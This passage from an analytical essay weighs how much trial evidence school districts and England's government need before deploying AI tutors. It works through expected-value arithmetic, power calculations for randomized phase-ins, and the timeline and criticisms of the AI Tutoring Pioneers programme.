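The choice among these positions depends heavily on what pupils would do without the tutor. Suppose a district's estimate of how much a tutor adds each year to what pupils would otherwise learn is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.05 SD and a standard deviation of 0.08 SD. The tutor then has a 27 percent chance of being useless or harmful. If the district waits two years for a trial that reveals the exact effect, its pupils forgo an expected 0.10 SD. The district then uses the tutor only if it works, which adds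 0.063 SD a year on average, or 0.013 SD more than using it without a trial. At that rate, it takes nearly eight years to make up for the loss, far longer than a result about one version is likely to hold.

Now suppose that the tutor replaces something pupils already benefit from.

| Expected effect compared with the alternative (SD a year) | Use the tutor now | Use it only if an exact trial is positive | What a two-year wait costs |
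|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.063 | 0.10 SD |
| 0 | 0 | +0.032 | Nothing |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.013 | Nothing; it avoids a loss of 0.10 SD |

In the last two rows, running a trial before deployment is clearly right. Real trials are less exact than assumed here, which makes waiting for one less worthwhile. Licence fees and lost lesson time would weigh against using the tutor at all.

Human tutoring is the most important thing an AI tutor might replace. According to the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, the human programmes with the best evidence have features such as regular sessions in the school day, groups of no more than four, and the same well-trained tutor throughout. A district that wants to replace sessions like these should ask for a trial in which the comparison group has human tutors. A district that wants AI to help its tutors can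 ask for less evidence, partly because an adult can ignore a bad suggestion. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a cost of about $20 per tutor a year and a gain of nine percentage points in mastery for pupils of lower-rated tutors.

| Feature of the deployment | Lighter requirement | Heavier requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' age | 16-year-olds revising for exams | Seven-year-olds learning to calculate |
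| Place in the school day | Extra practice at home | In place of lessons or human tutoring |
| Reversibility | One term, a few classes, easy to cancel | Several years, with staff or other programmes cut to pay for it |
| Cost | Low, in money and pupils' time | High in either |
| What pupils would otherwise get | Nothing, or an ordinary chatbot | Teaching that is known to work |

Deploying a tutor to younger pupils calls for more evidence, partly because most of the trials of conversational tutors described earlier involved teenagers or adults, and partly because a young child is probably less able to notice a wrong explanation. The requirement should also reflect how hard the deployment is to reverse. A school can cancel a subscription in a month, but pupils can't get back a lost year of mathematics, and rebuilding a team of human tutors takes much longer than a month.

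A single district can rarely pay for a large trial, but it is reasonable to demand one from a ministry or a developer with national sales. The Education Endowment Foundation plans to spend £7 million on up to 15 trials or similar evaluations of educational technology, or about £470,000 each if it funds all 15. A district that pays £20 a head for a tutor for 2,000 pupils would spend nearly 12 times its annual bill on such a trial. A country buying the same tutor for 450,000 pupils would spend about a twentieth of its annual bill.

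### A district that adopts a tutor in random order

A district can collect some evidence itself. Suppose it has 20 schools with 100 eligible pupils in each, and can train the staff of only ten schools this year. It picks the ten by lottery, and the others start next year. At the end of the first year it compares the two groups.

The smallest effect that such a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

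2.8 × √{(4/J) × [ρ(1 − R²) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²)/n]},

where J is the number of schools, n the number of pupils in each, ρ the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and R² the share of variation that a pre-test explains, both between and within schools. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.

With ρ = 0.15 and R² = 0.8, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.03 and 0.0017. Multiplying their sum by 4/20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.08, so the smallest effect the district can detect is about 0.22 SD (0.24 with a correction for having so few schools). Testing 1,000 pupils in each school would barely change this, because almost all the uncertainty comes from differences between schools. A good pre-test matters far more, since without one the smallest detectable effect would be 0.50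 SD.

| Design, with a pre-test | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| 20 schools, assigning schools | 0.22 |
| 60 schools, assigning schools | 0.13 |
| 155 schools, assigning schools | 0.08 |
| 20 schools, assigning four classes of 25 in each | 0.10 |
| 20 schools, assigning individual pupils | 0.05 |

The row for classes assumes that a tenth of the variation lies between classes in the same school, and the last two rows assume that the tutor works equally well everywhere.

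If the tutor's true effect is 0.08 SD, about what Khanmigo achieved in its second year, a district that assigns whole schools to use it or not has only a 17 percent chance of a significant result. The chance of an estimate below zero is nearly as large. Any significant positive estimate would be at least 0.16 SD, twice the true effect, so the district would expect too much from the tutor. The same comparison would have a 71 percent chance of detecting serious harm, such as the 0.2 SD drop in scores that plain GPT-4 caused in Turkey.

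A single district shouldn't require a positive result of its own before continuing, or treat a statistically insignificant result as proof that the tutor failed. It should look elsewhere for evidence of benefit, and use its phase-in to watch for harm and see whether pupils use the tutor. If it wants to measure a modest benefit itself, it has to randomize classes or pupils within schools, despite the practical problems. The phase-in comparison also ends when the remaining schools start using the tutor. Because gains sometimes appear only in the second year, a district that can bear the delay would learn more by having those schools wait two years.

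Eight such districts would have 160 schools, enough to detect an effect of 0.08 SD if the tutor works equally well in all of them. If its true effect typically differs by 0.05 SD from one district to another, about 11 districts would be needed. The districts would have to start in the same term, use tests that can be put on one scale, and agree beforehand to report whatever they find. They would also have to receive the same releases, or the pooled estimate would average over different tutors as well as different places. No district has much reason to organise this alone, so a state, a ministry or a large developer would have to do it.

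### England's AI Tutoring Pioneers programme

England's government is trying to develop, test and release tutors nationally in about two years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2026 | The government announces AI tutoring tools for schools by the end of 2027 |
| 16 April 2026 | It invites bids for up to eight contracts of £300,000 each |
| June 2026 | It chooses eight suppliers, with tests under teachers' supervision to begin in the summer |
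| September 2026 | Planned start of a separate four-year testbed for educational technology |
| 2027 | Successful tools become available nationally |
| 2029–30 | Last financial year of the testbed |

The announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, got its figure by counting pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16). It promised that the tools would complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. By April, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* had narrowed the programme to Years 9 and 10 but kept the figure of 450,000, which is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

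*AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the notice for a tender run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, required entrants to have a product that secondary-age pupils or their teachers had already used outside a laboratory. Entrants also had to show experience of delivering products at scale and bring three or four partner schools with at least 500 pupils in the two year groups. The notice didn't require a trial showing that pupils learned more, although it describes the evidence for existing tutors as limited. At least two of the winners, Eedi and Medly, have trials of their own.

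During the programme, the tools must meet the government's safety standards, and suppliers report on their impact at the end of the pilot. The April announcement doesn't specify how to measure that impact. Even the minimum of 500 pupils would allow a useful test. A supplier that randomly assigned them individually, and had a pre-test as good as the one in the district example, could detect an effect of about 0.10 SD. The government could have asked each supplier for that comparison, with someone other than the supplier marking the tests, for little more than the cost of the pilots.

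The government also plans national benchmarks, which are sets of classroom exchanges with marking criteria written with teachers. According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, the web page of the government's AI team, the benchmarks will ensure that models meet minimum standards before schools trial them, and are not yet meant to help schools judge which tools suit them. The school trials were due to begin in the summer of 2026, but in September the government still said it would develop the benchmarks.

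The larger trials are to come from the testbed, which Schools Week reports will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges and cost £23 million. It will start with up to 100 rapid evaluations, followed by the Education Endowment Foundation's trials of the most promising products. An even split of the schools across 100 evaluations would give each about ten. The DfE's *Expression of Interest* for the earlier pilot specified six to twelve weeks of testing with light-touch evaluation, and the DfE's report on testbeds warns that such quick tests may not meet the standards for judging impact.

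A year-long trial that began in September 2027 would finish about six months after the deadline for national release. In February the DfE's *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026) had described testing tools ahead of "any potential wider use", which left room for a decision not to release them. Officials could still decide against release, because the Pioneers contracts pay only for research and development, and the government will buy any tutors for schools separately. Neither the tender nor the award notice states what evidence of learning that purchase will require.

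Other government schemes won't fill the gap soon. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot could not substantiate most companies' claims about their products. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) describes a planned scheme that concentrates on safety, which ministers may make compulsory if too few companies take part. A tutor could therefore be certified without helping students learn.

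### What critics of the programme say

Becky Francis, who heads the Education Endowment Foundation, said evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The government had justified the programme with the Foundation's finding that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months. In those studies an adult did the tutoring, ideally in half-hour sessions three to five times a week for up to ten weeks. The figure estimates what pupils without a tutor are missing, but it doesn't predict how well software would tutor them. In June a £2.5 million fund opened to study how AI affects the way pupils learn, including whether they are letting it think for them (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*).

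Human tutors have asked the government to consult them before any rollout of AI tools. They fear that the tools will lack human oversight and put pupils' safety at risk (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). Supervised pilots partly address these concerns, but not for pupils who will later use an AI tutor at home.

Ben Williamson, an education researcher quoted in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026), argues that moving from prototype to pilot to national standard treats AI tutoring as settled, when the public ought to debate whether schools should have it. Better trials wouldn't meet this objection, because measuring a tutor's effect on test scores doesn't determine how much of a pupil's education should take place with software.

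The programme has also been unstable. Kenney (2026) reports in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* that Google, one of the eight original winners, left within weeks and PA Consulting replaced it. In September the new prime minister dissolved DSIT, leaving it unclear who would run the programme. There was still little detail on whether the tools would be chatbots or how closely teachers would supervise them.

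The government could keep its release date and still run a proper trial by releasing each tutor to schools in random order. It would offer the tutor to about 80 randomly chosen schools in autumn 2027 and to about 75 others a year later, and compare the two groups' pupils before the second group gets it. That comparison could detect an effect of 0.08 SD with fewer than a sixth as many schools as the testbed plans to recruit.
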